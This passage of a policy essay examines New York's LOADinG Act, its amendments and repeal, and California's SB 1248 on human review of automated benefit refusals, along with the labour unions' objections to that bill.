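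A visa department could run the same test on its officers. It could also compare approval rates and waiting times for similar applicants before and after it introduced the software. Without such a comparison, outsiders cannot easily evaluate the promise that software never refuses anyone.

One-way automation can also harm claimants by wrongly granting claims. In the benefits example, the program wrongly grants 900 claims, which can leave honest claimants with a debt. The office could spare them that debt by writing off overpayments it caused.

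### New York's rule on human review

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the LOADinG Act in December 2024. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), barred state agencies from using an automated system in any function related to delivering a benefit unless the system was under "continued and operational meaningful human review".

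The act defined that phrase, which few laws do. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it, and have the authority to change its decisions. The definition did not mention time for review or access to the claimant's evidence. It also described review of the decision-making process, so an agency might have argued that it could supervise the system without having anyone read each refusal. The act covered grants of benefits as well as refusals.

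Supporters sometimes described the act as stronger than it was. Union testimony on the New York State Assembly's website said that it "prohibits the use of AI in public assistance benefit determinations". That would be the exclusion rule, but the text allowed AI in those decisions under human review. Its definition of a benefit also left out federal programmes that the state administers, though a broader clause about people's rights and welfare might have covered them.

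The act covered software that applies "predefined rules" as well as systems that learn from data. A law meant to prevent another Robodebt would need to cover the first kind, because Robodebt ran on simple arithmetic. But former employees of the state tax department warned that the law could also cover automated tools that look for problems in millions of tax returns, according to Law360's *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations*.

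The rule never took effect. It was due to start a year after the act became law, but on 14 February 2025 Hochul signed amendments that removed both human review and the impact assessments, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reports. The amendments instead required agencies to publish a list of the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and the state to keep an inventory of AI systems. The change was easy to miss, and four months later a statement by New York State United Teachers (2025), a union, still described the February amendment as the source of a human-review requirement.

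The union was supporting a second bill, which passed in June 2025. One version on the New York State Senate's website would have extended the human-review rule to more government agencies. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). Williams, in *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Government AI Safeguards*, reported that it was unclear whether lawmakers had agreed to revise it in exchange for her signature.

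Less than three weeks later, the December law's sponsor introduced the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the state technology law* (2026), which repealed the article on automated decisions that the December law had created. The repeal became law in February 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*. The institute, a think tank that opposes the LOADinG Act, attributes the repeated reversals to closed-door negotiations.

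Job protections survived every round and now also cover local governments, schools and public universities. Public employers may not transfer an employee's existing duties to AI. If officials currently decide whether to refuse a claim, that clause may stop an agency from giving the decision to software, which would make it in effect an unintended ban on automated refusal.

The clause would serve claimants poorly, though. An official could still sign whatever the software proposed, and refusals that software already issued would not count as an employee's duty. The clause may also block automated grants, the part of automation that helps claimants most. The Manhattan Institute objects that the clause rules out nearly any productivity gain from AI. That may overstate its reach, since agencies could still use software to help employees do their existing work faster.

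### California's bill and why unions opposed it

SB 1248, which Cabaldon introduced in February 2026, combined the sign-off rule with the sole-basis rule. Under the bill, a state agency could not refuse a benefit or professional licence solely on the output of an automated system unless another law expressly allowed it. A human also had to review any output that pointed to a refusal.

Cabaldon said that the bill would let agencies automate straightforward approvals, but its wording made that doubtful. The text in CalMatters' *SB 1248* (2026) required an employee or another authorised person to verify any output that "may materially affect service levels" before the agency relied on it. Granting food assistance seems to qualify. If so, a person would have had to check every approval, and the bill would have done little about the delays that Cabaldon wanted to reduce.

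The bill had other gaps. It let agencies use software to check whether an application met "minimum eligibility thresholds", without explaining how this fitted with the ban on sole reliance. It required applications to contain every field and attachment, so a website could turn people away for a missing document before the agency had made a decision that could be reviewed. A ban should count a blocked form as a refusal. The bill also excluded calculators and databases, which might have exempted a program like Robodebt, and it named no one to enforce it.

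Two Senate committees approved the bill with no votes against it. The opposition came from the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the California Federation of Labor Unions. They did not object to protecting claimants from automated refusals. In a letter to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, they gave seven reasons for opposing the bill. These reasons fall into two groups.

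Some of the unions' objections concerned the quality of decisions. They argued that software can't replicate the judgment that eligibility decisions often need, that it may repeat biases in its data, and that the public relies on trained employees for fair treatment. They objected that the bill set no clear standard for human review, so each programme might invent its own. They also thought that requiring review only for refusals would weaken oversight of "equally consequential decisions". They wrote that employees should be "in command" of these systems and not merely "in the loop".

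The unions' other concerns were about employees. They feared that automation would erode skills, downgrade positions and eventually displace staff. They also expected new forms of monitoring and discipline, and warned that employees could be blamed for errors made by systems they had not designed and could not audit.

The unions also complained about the process. AFSCME said Cabaldon's office had written an earlier bill on automated decisions by local agencies without consulting the workers' representatives, and SEIU said there had been too little engagement on this bill too. Melhado's *In California, labor and lawmakers at odds over guardrails for agencies' AI* reports that SEIU's largest group of state workers was about to begin contract talks and that the union thought the bill could interfere with them. Cabaldon replied that he did not intend it to.

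The unions have an obvious interest in protecting jobs, but some of their points would matter even if no jobs were at risk. A bill that requires officials to review refusals but sets no standard for the review encourages them to sign off within a minute, and they may then be blamed for errors that nobody could catch in that time.

The argument for reviewing approvals as well as refusals is convincing for some licences, since a wrongly issued nursing licence could endanger patients. It is weaker for benefits, where most reviews of approvals would only delay payments to eligible people.

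New York's unions supported their state's act, which required review and also protected jobs. SB 1248 contained no job protections. That difference may explain much of the contrast, but neither side has tested this by offering Californian unions the same clause.

The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 14 May 2026, and it went no further. The record contains no reason. Cost may have mattered as much as the unions did. According to CalMatters, the Department of General Services estimated a cost of $5.28 million a year for 31 permanent positions, and the Department of Technology estimated $574,000 for two more. Nobody could say what human review would cost the agencies that make the decisions.

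Part of the difficulty was that the state officially had almost no such systems to regulate. When the Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems, 198 replied and none reported one. Yet Cabaldon told the April hearing that county offices would be "completely overwhelmed" without the system that determines eligibility for Medi-Cal. The state's definition covers only systems that "assist or replace" human discretion, and agencies may have concluded that a system applying fixed rules does neither. SB 1248 used nearly the same definition, so they could have concluded that the ban didn't apply to such a system either.
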